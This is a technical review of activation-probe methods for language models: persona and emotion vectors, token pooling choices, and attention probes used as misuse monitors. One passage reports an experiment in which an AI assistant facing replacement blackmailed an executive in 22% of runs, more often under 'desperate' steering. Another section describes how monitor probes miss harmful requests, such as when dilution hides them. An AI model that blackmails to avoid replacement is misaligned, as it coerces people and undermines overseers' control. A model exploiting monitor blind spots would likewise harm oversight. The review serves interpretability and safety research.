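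*Neural Transparency* (2025) applies the recipe to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters:

1. Claude Haiku 3.5 writes five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that come before a conversation. One prompt in each pair tells the Llama model to show the trait, and the other tells it to show the opposite.
2. The Llama model answers a set of questions under every system prompt, which gives 400 responses.
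3. The researchers keep a response to a positive prompt if its rating for the trait is above 50, and a response to a negative prompt if its rating is below 50.
4. They average the activations over all tokens of each response, then over the responses in each class.
5. They subtract the negative mean from the positive mean.

Filtering the two classes separately can leave them with different mixes of questions. Suppose half the questions are about money and half about family, and the model obeys an instruction to be selfish only when the question is about money. The positive class then contains only answers about money, while the negative class contains both kinds, so the difference of means includes half the contrast between money and family. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) avoids this by filtering pairs of answers to the same question. It keeps a pair only if the positive answer scores at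 least 50 and the negative one below 50, then averages the differences within pairs.

Researchers usually choose the layer based on steering results. *Persona Vectors in Games* uses layer 20 of 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B because the effects there were stable and interpretable. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses the layer about halfway through the model for all traits, citing earlier steering work. A layer that works well for steering isn't necessarily the best for detection, as Sadeghi and Becker's results for truth in a late layer of LLaMA showed.

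*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method for 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost". The model answered the same 240 questions under five system prompts for each role, giving 1,200 responses per role. A judge model sorted the responses by whether the model played the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers averaged the activations over all response tokens at the middle layer. To get the Assistant Axis, they subtracted the mean for fully played roles from the mean for the model's ordinary responses. A response's position along this axis measures how close it is to the model's default character.

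The main components of variation among the roles explained only 19.4 to 33.6% of the activation variance in 18,777 ordinary chat responses. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and syntax. If so, a persona probe has to detect its signal among these larger differences.

### Emotion vectors from stories

The 171 emotion directions that Henry describes come from Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. For each emotion, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 one-paragraph stories, 12 on each of 100 everyday topics, such as a neighbour who wants to install a fence. They told the model to convey the emotion through behaviour, dialogue and physical sensations, and never to use its name or a direct synonym.

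Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activations in each story from the 50th token on, by which point they expected the emotion to be apparent. Starting there also leaves out the start token, which has an oversized activation vector. They then averaged over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions. Because the stories for every emotion covered the same topics, the subtraction removes most of the topics' contribution.

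The resulting directions sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write emotionally neutral dialogues and computed the principal components of their activations. They took enough components, *u*₁ to *u*ₘ, to explain half the variance, and removed them from each emotion vector *w*:

*w*′ = *w* − (*u*₁ · *w*)*u*₁ − … − (*u*ₘ · *w*)*u*ₘ

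After this step, changes in the activations along those components don't affect the emotion score. Fisher's formula only reduces the weight of noisy directions, whereas this method removes them. In the earlier toy case with variances of 1 and 9, dropping the noisy entry gives an AUROC of 0.92, close to the 0.93 from Fisher's formula and well above the 0.81 from the plain difference. But the method can discard useful signal if a component that varies a lot in neutral text also carries emotion. In practice, it smoothed some token-to-token fluctuations, and the qualitative findings also held without it.

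Sofroniew and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, because layers around this depth seemed to represent the emotion relevant to the text the model was about to write. Early layers mostly reflected the emotional tone of individual words.

### New text, choices and steering

Sofroniew and colleagues first scored a large collection of documents and chats that they hadn't used to compute the vectors. The highest-scoring passages for each vector generally showed the right emotion. The researchers also varied a single number in otherwise identical prompts, such as the dose in "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain". The emotion scores changed with the danger of the dose, which a probe that only recognised emotional words couldn't detect.

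They then tested whether the scores predict the model's choices. Claude chose one activity from each pair drawn from a set of 64, and the researchers turned the choices into an Elo rating for each activity. Scores on the tokens describing an activity correlated with its rating at 0.71 for the "blissful" vector and −0.74 for "hostile". Adding the "blissful" vector at those tokens raised an activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

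Much of this result may come from a general contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions. The more positive the emotion, the higher its vector's correlation with preference tended to be (correlation 0.76). The experiment is therefore good evidence that the vectors affect choices, but weaker evidence that the "blissful" vector captures anything the "cheerful" vector doesn't.

A steering test on blackmail separates the emotions better. In one scenario, an AI assistant learns that a company plans to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical activation norm, raised this to 72%, while steering with "calm" lowered it to 0%. Across the blackmail tests, both "happy" and "sad" lowered the rate, so neither how pleasant an emotion is nor a general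 disturbance of the model explains the effect.

Lu and colleagues also tested their direction by steering, and found that pushing activations away from the Assistant end of the axis made models more willing to adopt other identities. They averaged the score over the tokens of each conversation turn to track how far the model had moved from its default character. Emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature tended to move it away from that character, while coding and other bounded tasks kept it in place.

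### Before the response or during it

Some papers use the last prompt token instead of averaging over the response. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) computes its directions at the last token of prompts such as "You are an outgoing, energetic individual." The difference of means can therefore separate two kinds of instruction before the model has shown any of the behaviour. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) records the last prompt token, the first response token and the response average, but uses only the last prompt token in its experiments because that token reflects the model's state before generation.

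*Persona Matters* computes directions from the prompt average, the last prompt token and the response average, but uses the response average to match its accompanying code. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) also averages over response tokens, for traits that matter in a therapist, such as empathy and excessive validation. These choices reflect what the researchers wanted to study or what their software already did, so they provide little guidance on which tokens give the best trait probe.

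Sofroniew and colleagues directly compared emotion scores at different token positions, using eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from that of a suitable reply. In one, a user casually dismisses several weeks of chest pains. They scored the punctuation at the end of the user's message, the colon after "Assistant", and the average of the first 20 response tokens. Scores at the colon correlated with the response average at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for scores at the user's punctuation. Both tokens come just before the response, so distance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The model already seems to represent the tone of its reply at the colon, though eight prompts are a small sample.

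A conversation can also involve more than one speaker's emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues generated dialogues in which the user and the assistant had independently assigned emotions. They averaged activations over the assistant's tokens, grouping them once by the assistant's emotion and once by the user's. The two resulting directions for the same emotion were nearly at right angles. The direction for the current speaker's emotion was similar whether the speaker was the user or the assistant, and it resembled the direction from the stories.

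Averaging a story-based emotion score over a whole conversation mixes the user's emotions with the assistant's, which averaging each turn separately avoids. But even within a turn, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion vectors track the emotion relevant to the current or next phrase rather than a lasting state. A high average anger score may come from mild anger throughout a response or from strong anger in one sentence.

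### Averaging 128 generated tokens

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared prompt tokens and response tokens more systematically, though not for traits. They gave 1,024 image captions to the language model Qwen3-14B, each with an instruction to imagine the scene, and let it write 128 tokens for each. They then tested whether captions of similar images had similar activations in the model's final layer. Their reference for image similarity was DINOv2, a vision model that had processed the images.

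Their main measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). If *u*ᵢ is the language model's vector for caption *i* and *v*ᵢ is the vision model's vector for the matching image, the researchers compute the similarity of every pair of captions and every pair of images:

*K*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ and *L*ᵢⱼ = *v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ

They centre both tables of similarities, which removes the average level of each row and column, and compare them:

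CKA = ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ / √(⟨*K*, *K*⟩⟨*L*, *L*⟩)

⟨*K*, *L*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two tables. The resulting score works like a correlation, with a value of 1 if the tables have the same pattern and about 0 if they are unrelated. Wang and colleagues used a debiased version, which leaves out each item's similarity to itself and adjusts the centring. The ordinary version can give high scores for unrelated vectors when they have many entries and there are few samples.

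The second measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each caption, the researchers found the ten closest captions according to the language model and the ten closest images according to the vision model. If three of the ten items match, the overlap is 0.3. With 1,024 items, chance would give about 0.01.

| Reading of the generated tokens | CKA | Neighbour overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 0.411 | 0.154 |
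| Maximum of each activation entry | 0.351 | 0.124 |
| Average weighted by the model's attention | 0.293 | 0.098 |
| Best single position | 0.291 | 0.091 |

The mean did best on both measures, even though Wang and colleagues picked the best single position by its alignment with the images. They took the maximum separately for each entry of the vector, so the result doesn't apply to keeping the highest token score. The attention weights weren't trained for this task, unlike those of an attention probe.

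The last generated token did especially badly. In a test of how well each reading recovered the ten nearest images, it scored 0.029, compared with 0.121 for the mean. Generation stopped at 128 tokens whether or not the model had finished, and one of the paper's sample texts ends with the word "Now", a token unlikely to hold a summary of the scene.

### Why the prompt average gained less

Averaging the prompt tokens gave a CKA of only 0.184, about the same as using single tokens near the end of the prompt. Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to causal attention, since early prompt tokens can't attend to the rest of the caption.

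Generated tokens are also subject to causal attention, but each can attend to the whole caption, like the tokens in the second copy of the sentence in Springer and colleagues' repetition experiment. The generated text also adds relevant information. For a caption about Dublin's closed Poolbeg power station, it included where the station was and when it had closed.

In the test of ten nearest images, averaging over the caption's tokens scored 0.078, while using only its last token scored 0.062. So the average can be a better choice than the last token, even if it doesn't beat the best position in the prompt.

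The average also depends on which model wrote the text. When Qwen3 processed text by OLMo3, a weaker model, alignment first rose and then fell as more tokens entered the average. Wang and colleagues suspect that Qwen3's representation degrades when the text conflicts with its knowledge, as when OLMo3 placed the Dublin power station in Ontario. By contrast, when Lu and colleagues ran responses from Gemma's chat version through its base version, which has had no training as an assistant, they found nearly identical components of variation among roles in the two versions.

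### Mixing segments, runs and views

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the gain comes from one good part of the response. They averaged the first, middle and last thirds separately and combined the three vectors:

*h* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *w*₃*h*₃

The researchers tried 210 combinations of weights, all zero or positive and adding up to 1. Mixtures of all three thirds aligned better than any third alone. The same happened when they divided the thirds further, and when the three vectors came from separate responses to the same prompt with different random seeds. Mixing also beat using any single vector when the vectors came from captions of three regions of one image.

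Wang and colleagues conclude that tokens carry complementary information. To check whether averaging alone raises the measure, they shuffled the captions and images so that they no longer matched, and the advantage of mixing disappeared. Adding random noise to the mean lowered its alignment for correct pairs but not for shuffled ones.

These controls show that averaging doesn't create alignment where there is none, but they don't rule out that it only reduces noise around a signal every segment shares. If three responses to one prompt contain the same signal and independent noise, their average aligns better even though no response adds new information. The regional captions are better evidence for complementary information because they describe different parts of the image.

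Probe accuracy can differ from alignment between representation spaces because CKA compares the whole arrangement of the texts, while a probe uses only one direction. Suppose activations have 1,000 entries, each with noise of standard deviation 1, and a trait moves one entry from −2 to 2. The trait accounts for about 0.4% of the total variance, so it hardly affects the similarities between texts, but a probe on that entry would have an AUROC of 0.998. Averaging could also improve alignment with images while weakening a trait's signal, since an image contains no information about the tone of a reply. The result supports response averages as summaries of content, but researchers would still have to compare trait probes directly.

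### What else the average contains

Using the same questions for every class balances the topics in the prompts, but the model can introduce other topics in its responses. If the question is how to spend a bonus, an altruistic persona may write about charities and a selfish one about cars. The difference of means will then reflect charities and cars as well as altruism.

Typical words cause a similar problem. Banning the names of emotions from the stories stops the vectors from relying on those names, but the model uses stock descriptions instead. In two of the five sample stories for "nervous", a character wipes sweaty palms on their jeans. The same detail appears in one sample for "guilty" and one for "desperate". A vector averaged over 1,200 stories could include some of this imagery.

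Sofroniew and colleagues checked for such influences in several ways. Within the training stories, the vectors scored highest on the parts that conveyed the emotion. When the researchers steered the model and asked "What just happened?", it didn't describe events from the stories. On a set of test texts, vectors computed from dialogues gave similar scores to vectors computed from stories, with an average *R*² of 0.66 across emotions. The researchers still expect some influence of the dataset to remain.

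The instruction is harder to separate from the trait. If the system prompt stays in the context, every response token can attend to a sentence such as "You are an outgoing, energetic individual," so the average over the response also includes the model's representation of the instruction. *PERSONA* (2026) had different models write the contrasting system prompts and found that the resulting vectors still steered LLaMA-3-8B well. The vectors are therefore unlikely to depend on one model's phrasing, but every version still told the model to show the trait. A more direct check would be to remove the system prompt, run the same responses through the model again and recompute the direction.

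Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a direction that tracks a character's emotion even when the character doesn't express it. Each training dialogue began with a description of how the character felt. The character then expressed the emotion, hid it or talked about something else. A logistic regression probe on the character's tokens chose among 15 emotions with an accuracy of 39 to 83% on held-out dialogues, depending on the situation, where chance is 7%. But on natural documents the probe's scores were very low, and the passages that scored highest contained little discernible emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned peculiarities of the training data. One of these may be the opening description, because attention could carry information from it to the character's tokens, and most natural documents lack such a description.

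## When a few tokens carry the concept: token scores and the maximum

Averaging over a whole story works well for an emotion that runs through it, but it dilutes a passing reference to rental equipment that takes up three tokens in a 100-token answer. For concepts like this, researchers often use the maximum token score instead.

### Five hundred concepts in AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 positive training examples by working the concept into answers to instructions. The 72 negatives were the Gemma model's ordinary answers to other instructions. The test set also included hard negatives, which use a related word in an unrelated sense, such as a text that mentions a river bank when the concept is about finance.

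The researchers computed the difference-of-means direction from per-token means, so every token in a positive text counts as positive, including "the".

The paper gives two accounts of how token scores become a passage score. Its task definition and its descriptions of two of the other methods use the highest token score, but its results section describes the score as the mean over tokens. The paper doesn't compare the two rules, so the results are better evidence about the directions than about the maximum.

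| Method | Average AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Difference of means | 0.942 |
| Logistic probe trained on single tokens | 0.940 |
| Asking a language model to rate the text | 0.929 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen with the training labels | 0.917 |
| Word counts | 0.914 |
| Sparse autoencoder, direction chosen by its description | 0.695 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few directions chosen from thousands. Another model then writes a description of what each direction responds to, and AxBench took its concepts from these descriptions. The directions were poor at detecting their own concepts, with an AUROC of 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead used the training labels to pick the best direction for each concept, the AUROC rose to 0.917, so much of the failure was due to the descriptions.

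Word counts came within 0.03 of the best method, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical biases in generated text. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positives and the hard negatives but not the ordinary negatives, so a classifier could also score better by recognising which model wrote a text. The probes had a clearer advantage when the concept was rare. When 3,600 extra negatives reduced the positives to about 1% of the texts, the F1 of difference of means at layer 10 of the smaller model fell from 0.92 to 0.71, while the F1 of word counts fell from 0.88 to 0.53.

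Detection performance was again a poor predictor of steering performance. Difference of means and the logistic probe detected concepts almost equally well, but their average steering scores were 0.24 and 0.10, respectively, on a scale from 0 to 2.

### Why generated texts suit the maximum

GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive texts under instructions to include elements related to the concept, even if the result wasn't fully coherent. It could easily comply by adding a phrase or two to an otherwise ordinary answer. For hard negatives, the instructions were to include just a single word in the middle of the response. In texts built this way, the evidence is at only a few positions, so the maximum should beat the mean.

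The list of concepts also favors the maximum. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are often skewed towards token-level concepts and miss high-level abstractions. For a concept such as "terms related to root in mathematical contexts", one mention can make a text a clear positive, but it takes more than one bitter sentence to make a review bitter. The test responses also averaged about 90 tokens. The maximum tends to grow with text length, and texts of similar length hide this.

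Later comparisons of the maximum gave conflicting results. It did worse than the last token's score in all six of Sadeghi and Becker's tests, which used a direction fitted at last tokens. It did best in all six main comparisons in *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025), where labels for individual tokens also made it possible to check where the high scores fell.

### Overlapping scores inside and outside the span

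Goldberg and colleagues used texts with annotations marking the words that express a concept, such as joy, and photographs with marked regions. Each image token stands for a patch of the photograph. Their main results come from linear classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct, which processes both text and images.

For each concept, they compared the scores of tokens inside the marked spans with those of tokens in samples without the concept. They left out unmarked tokens in samples that do contain it, because attention may have carried the concept to them. On OpenSurfaces, a set of photographs labelled for materials and surfaces, the two distributions overlapped heavily. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens inside the marked regions scored above the 98th percentile of tokens from samples without the concept.

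This figure is too weak to support Goldberg and colleagues' conclusion that most tokens inside a region are largely indistinguishable from the background. If both distributions were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a uniform shift of 1.8 would put 40% of the inside tokens above that percentile, and a single token's score would still separate the two groups with an AUROC of 0.90. The shape of the distributions is better evidence. Scores inside the regions had a long upper tail that grew with depth, while much of the rest stayed where the outside tokens' scores were.

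They call the tokens in this tail SuperActivators, and their detector reports a concept if a sample contains at least one. This amounts to taking the maximum and comparing it with a threshold. They chose the threshold and the layer for each concept on validation data, and did the same for the other readings. The F1 scores, averaged over concepts with more weight on frequent ones, were:

| Dataset | Random token | Last token | Mean | Whole-sample vector | Prompting | Maximum |
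| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PERSUADE (essays) | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan (text) | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions (emotions) | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| COCO (photographs) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

The maximum beat the best alternative by 9 to 12 points on the texts, by 14 points on COCO, and by 6 and 11 points on the other two photograph sets.

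The last token did no better than a random one, which is surprising given its AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 for truth and sentiment. An essay's last token is unlikely to encode a claim from the second paragraph. But the paper also defines each of these readings as a rule applied to scores on one concept vector, so the last token may have done poorly because of the same mismatch that hurt the maximum in Sadeghi and Becker's tests. A direction fitted at last tokens could do much better.

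### How attention could stretch the tail

Goldberg and colleagues offer a mechanism for the tail. Suppose an attention head looks for a concept and also writes it, so that a token with a high score attends mostly to other tokens with high scores and adds what it finds there to its own. If *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, one pass through the head gives

new *s*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ + λ(*a*ᵢ₁*s*₁ + … + *a*ᵢₙ*s*ₙ)

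where the weights *a*ᵢⱼ are proportional to exp(γ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ) and add up to 1 for each *i*. The constants γ and λ set how strongly the head looks for the concept and how strongly it writes it.

If 98 of 100 tokens score 0, one scores 1 and one scores 2, and γ and λ both equal 1, then one pass changes the scores to 0.03, 1.16 and 2.73. The gap between the top two tokens grows from 1 to 1.57, while the gap between the second token and the rest grows only from 1 to 1.13. Goldberg and colleagues prove that gaps always grow in this model, and that gaps between higher scores grow faster when the attention-weighted scores are skewed upwards. If the passes continue, all the high tokens end up attending to the highest one and receive nearly equal amounts, so their relative differences fade, but on this account real models run out of layers before that happens.

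The theoretical model leaves out the other heads and the feed-forward parts, though the paper extends the result to a limited amount of noise from them. Goldberg and colleagues also looked for such heads and found some for every concept in every language model they tested. This is weak evidence, because they only tested whether a head's reading and writing both align positively with the concept, and about a quarter of heads would pass if the signs were random. Removing the heads is a better test, and it narrowed the gap between the tail and the rest more than removing random heads did. The theory doesn't explain why a few tokens score higher to begin with.

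### What the cut-off shows

Goldberg and colleagues point out that a good result for the maximum doesn't by itself show that only a few tokens carry the concept, because the maximum would also work if most tokens inside the span scored well above the background. They therefore kept the rule and varied the threshold, choosing each value so that a set share of the tokens inside the span exceeded it. For most concepts, F1 was highest when that share was 5 to 10%. Fixing the share at 10% still beat the strongest alternative reading on seven of eight datasets, and on the eighth the confidence intervals overlapped.

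A detector that fires on any single token needs a high threshold wherever the evidence lies, because every token is another chance of a false alarm. This peak is therefore not proof that the reliable evidence is confined to the tail, although they read it that way. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, and the concept raises the scores of 40 of them by exactly 1.8. The noise is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.1 between tokens. All 40 tokens are equally informative, so there is no special tail. The maximum still has an AUROC of about 0.95, compared with 0.78 for the mean. With equal numbers of positive and negative texts, the maximum's F1 is highest at a threshold that only about 9% of the concept's tokens exceed.

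A uniform shift can therefore produce the 40% overlap figure, the advantage over the mean and the peak below 10%. The long tail in the plotted distributions still favours Goldberg and colleagues' reading, but the sweep adds little support. One could test whether the other tokens carry evidence by dropping the extreme tokens from each text, refitting the threshold and measuring how well the remaining tokens detect the concept. Detection should collapse if the concept is confined to the tail, but it would hardly worsen in the invented example.

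The pattern also depends on how the direction was found. For directions from sparse autoencoders, F1 was similar across cut-offs. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that training the autoencoder had already lowered the weak scores.

### Why span labels are a stronger test

With passage labels, we can check whether a probe gave a joyful text a high score, but not whether it did so because of the joy. The highest score may have come from a signature, a date or a habit of the author. With span labels, we can check whether the highest-scoring token is part of the text that expresses joy. If the spans cover a fifth of the tokens, and the highest-scoring token falls inside a span in only about a fifth of the positive texts, as it would by chance, the probe is responding to something else about those texts, however high its AUROC.

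Comparing tokens within one text also holds the author, topic and length constant, which otherwise takes careful matching. But attention can carry information from the span to tokens outside it. The full stop after a joyful clause may hold the clause's sentiment, as Tigges and colleagues found for film reviews and party stories, so a high score there isn't necessarily an error. Goldberg and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their outside tokens from other texts, but without matching, differences between the texts could explain some of the separation they measured. In causal models, a compromise is to use the tokens before the span, which can't contain anything from it. For a concept such as bureaucratic style, the span is the whole text, so span labels add nothing.

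Goldberg and colleagues also used the marked spans to grade attribution maps, which estimate how much each input token contributes to a target. The target is usually the concept vector. They tested nine attribution methods with that target and with the average activation of the SuperActivators in the sample. With the concept vector, the maps' F1 against the marked spans in the essays was only 0.25 to 0.40. The SuperActivator average did as well or better for all nine methods, in both the essays and COCO.

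The new maps also did better when the researchers added or removed the highest-ranked tokens and tracked the similarity to the target. Those scores are harder to interpret, because the two kinds of map have different targets and a text resembles an average of its own activations more than it resembles a general concept vector. The agreement with human labels doesn't have this problem, but it covers only samples with at least one SuperActivator, so it leaves out texts the detector missed.

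### A different maximum for company reports

Hazenoot and colleagues, whose test with mixed paragraphs favoured the mean, also compared poolings on single sentences. They had 2,000 labelled sentences for each of three topics and trained a separate probe for each pooling. Their best result on environmental content came from the last token, and their best results on social and governance content came from max pooling. These are the accuracies for two of the topics:

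| Model | Environmental, last | Environmental, max | Social, last | Social, mean | Social, max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.921 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.951 | 0.950 | 0.903 | 0.911 | 0.922 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.943 | 0.945 | 0.905 | 0.917 | 0.920 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.949 | 0.945 | 0.913 | 0.915 | 0.920 |

The last token's lead on environmental content is about two sentences in 2,000, and max pooling was ahead in two of the four models. On social content, max pooling led in all four, by 0.7 to 1.9 points over the last token and by 0.3 to 1.1 over the mean. Because all four models classified the same sentences, their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent tests would be. On governance, the best max-pooled probe scored 0.864, and the same model's last-token probe scored 0.860.

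The wrapper around each sentence also helped the last-token probes. It usually defined the topic and asked whether the text addressed it, so the last token came just before the model would answer. Last-token probes depended more on which wrapper was used, too. Across seven wrappers for governance, their accuracy varied by 3.2 to 4.8 points, depending on the model, compared with 0.6 to 2.4 points for mean-pooled probes.

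"Max pooling" here is the entry-by-entry version, not the highest token score. If *h*ₜᵢ is entry *i* of token *t*, the two rules are

entry by entry: *w*₁ maxₜ *h*ₜ₁ + *w*₂ maxₜ *h*ₜ₂ + …

highest token score: maxₜ (*w*₁*h*ₜ₁ + *w*₂*h*ₜ₂ + …)

In the first line each entry can come from a different token, while in the second all entries come from the same token. The vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 entries, so in a text of 30 tokens each token would supply 137 entries on average. An entry-by-entry maximum can combine entries from "wages" at the start of a sentence with entries from "safety" at the end, which the highest token score can't do. Its win on social content therefore isn't evidence that a single token reveals the topic.

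### Cue words, ceilings and summary tokens

Even when the highest token score works well, the probe may be detecting only a cue word. A probe for governance could respond to "board" and "audit" regardless of how the sentence uses them. Hazenoot and colleagues' word-count classifier, which used single words and pairs, reached 0.856 on governance, less than a point below the best probe. It trailed by 6.8 points on environmental content and 5.7 on social content, so cue words explain less there. AxBench's hard negatives test for this problem by using a word in another sense, where a probe that detects only the word will still fire. Replacing the highest-scoring word with a paraphrase would be another check.

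When the last token, the mean and the maximum all give AUROCs near 1, the success of one doesn't show where the concept is. On the environmental test sentences, for example, their AUROCs for Qwen-3-14B were 0.981, 0.982 and 0.987. Token scores can also level off within a text. If a writer reveals halfway through that a story is a joke, attention may raise every later token to a similar high score. The maximum then picks one of many equivalent tokens, while the mean still includes the first half.

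The highest score may also belong to a summary token. If a full stop's activation combines information about mild disapproval from twenty words, deleting any one of those words would barely lower the full stop's score, and a reader asked to mark the disapproving span would mark the whole sentence.

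## Learned weights and long inputs: probes used as monitors

The mean, the maximum and the last token each suit a different distribution of evidence, so choosing one means guessing where the evidence lies. An attention probe instead learns from labelled passages how much each token should count. Developers are interested in using such probes as monitors, which check every request to a deployed model for signs of misuse or danger. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. But a monitor is also run on texts unlike its training data, some thousands of times longer, and weights that work on short texts can fail on long ones.

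### A three-token example

An attention probe scores each token with *v* and weights it in proportion to exp(*q* · *h*ₜ). Suppose a probe for dangerous requests reads a message about using a jammer for research purposes. The table shows invented scores for three of its tokens and the weights they produce:

| Token | *v* · *h* | *q* · *h* | Weight | Weight if *q* is zero | Weight if *q* is five times as large |
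| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| jammer | 4 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| research | −1 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| purposes | 0 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| **Passage score** | | | **−0.31** | **1.00** | **−0.99** |

When *q* is zero, the score is the mean of the token scores. A large *q* puts nearly all the weight on "research", so the score approaches that token's score of −1. The highest token score is 4, so an attention probe that puts nearly all its weight on one token doesn't necessarily return the maximum. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* gives a real example, in which the probe scored "jammer" as high-stakes but put the most weight on "research" and "purposes", and classified the text as low-stakes.

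The example also shows why the passage score isn't linear in the activations. Doubling every activation would double the mean from 1 to 2 but change the attention score from −0.31 to −1.61, because doubling *q* · *h* also shifts more weight to "research". So no single direction describes the probe. A researcher who uses *v* alone as the concept direction, for steering or for comparison with other probes, leaves out *q*, which determines how much weight each token gets.

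### Where learned weights didn't help

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, extended the attention probe in two ways. It used several heads, each with its own *q* and *v*, and added up their outputs. It also added a learned position term to the weights:

*a*ₜ is proportional to exp(*q* · *h*ₜ + *bt*)

A positive *b* gives later tokens more weight. If *q* is zero and *b* is 3, the last token of a long text gets 95% of the weight, so this probe can closely approximate both a mean probe and a last-token probe.

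EleutherAI compared mean, last-token and attention probes on activations from two small Gemma models. On one collection of datasets, which includes product reviews, news articles and questions to a bank, mean probes were generally more accurate than last-token probes. Attention probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes on this collection, while those with one head gave mixed results. On a second collection, called Neurons In A Haystack, last-token probes were generally more accurate than mean probes. One-head attention probes also beat mean probes there, but even eight-head probes were not clearly better than last-token probes.

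This last result is surprising, because the attention probe could have learned the same function as the last-token probe. But training doesn't always find a probe's best parameters. EleutherAI started *q* at zero, which makes the attention weights uniform if the position term is also near zero, and trained for 500 steps. The probe then had to learn from limited data both which tokens to weight and what to detect in them.

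Mean probes did better when trained with LBFGS, an optimiser that suits small, smooth problems, than with AdamW, the usual optimiser for neural networks. The eight-head probe always beat mean probes trained with AdamW and usually beat those trained with LBFGS. Training every probe with AdamW would therefore have overstated the benefit of learned weights.

The weights can help researchers find out what a probe relies on. EleutherAI's one-head probe, for example, attended to gender-related words in short biographies. But a heavily weighted word may be a summary token rather than the evidence itself.

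### Six rules for high-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tests learned weights on a harder problem, where the test texts differ from the training texts. The probes detect whether a conversation could lead to serious real-world consequences, such as medical or financial harm. GPT-4o wrote pairs of high- and low-stakes situations, then messages that people in those situations might send. The training set has about 8,000 of these messages, in four languages and with various tones and lengths. Classifiers based on word counts reached 88.9% accuracy on the training data but did far worse than the attention probe on the test sets.

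The six test sets came from existing sources: conversations with assistants, medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues, tool use, social media posts and prompts written to provoke harmful answers. Their average lengths ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 in the synthetic data. GPT-4o labelled these texts too, so a probe's score measures how closely it matches GPT-4o's classification of high stakes. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels in 87% of cases.

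The researchers trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B with six scoring rules: the mean, the maximum, the last token, the highest average over any 40 consecutive tokens, attention weights and softmax weights. The softmax rule uses a single direction *w* both to score tokens and to weight them:

*a*ₜ is proportional to exp(*w* · *h*ₜ / φ)

A large φ brings the score close to the mean, and a small φ brings it close to the maximum. With token scores of 4, −1 and 0, as in the jammer example, the softmax score is 2.0 for φ = 5, the value used in the paper, and 3.9 for φ = 1. The softmax score is never below the mean, because higher-scoring tokens always get more weight, but an attention probe's score can be, as the −0.31 in the example shows. Softmax weights can also concentrate on too few tokens, as Finke and colleagues found in SimpleStories, though a φ of 5 makes that less likely.

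Attention, softmax and the mean worked best, with only small differences between them. Attention had the highest average AUROC on the development sets, at more than 0.95. On the six test sets it averaged about 0.916, and softmax scored slightly higher. The paper gives the AUROCs of the other rules only in a plot. The last token was consistently poor. The maximum and the 40-token window were also weaker overall, but nearly matched the best rules on the doctor–patient dialogues.

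The researchers suggest that judging the stakes often requires context from every token, while a few specific words may be enough in the doctor–patient dialogues. They trained a separate probe for each rule, so a direction fitted at the last token, as in Sadeghi and Becker's test, can't explain why the maximum did worse. Text length may have contributed, because lengths varied widely within most of the test sets and the maximum tends to rise with length.

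Learned weights didn't prevent dilution. The attention probe's score could fall when a harmful request followed a harmless one, as in a prompt that asked for a Barcelona itinerary and then for ways to harass people in the street. The attention and softmax probes also needed a minimum amount of training data to outperform the mean probe, which did best on smaller sets. The number of parameters can't fully explain this, because a softmax probe has no more parameters than a mean probe.

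Despite an average AUROC of 0.916, the researchers' best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes texts when false alarms were limited to 1% of low-stakes ones. The AUROC was above 0.99 on held-out synthetic messages, the kind of text used in training, so testing only on those would have hidden most of the errors. Adding as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the probes significantly.

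### From short prompts to a million tokens

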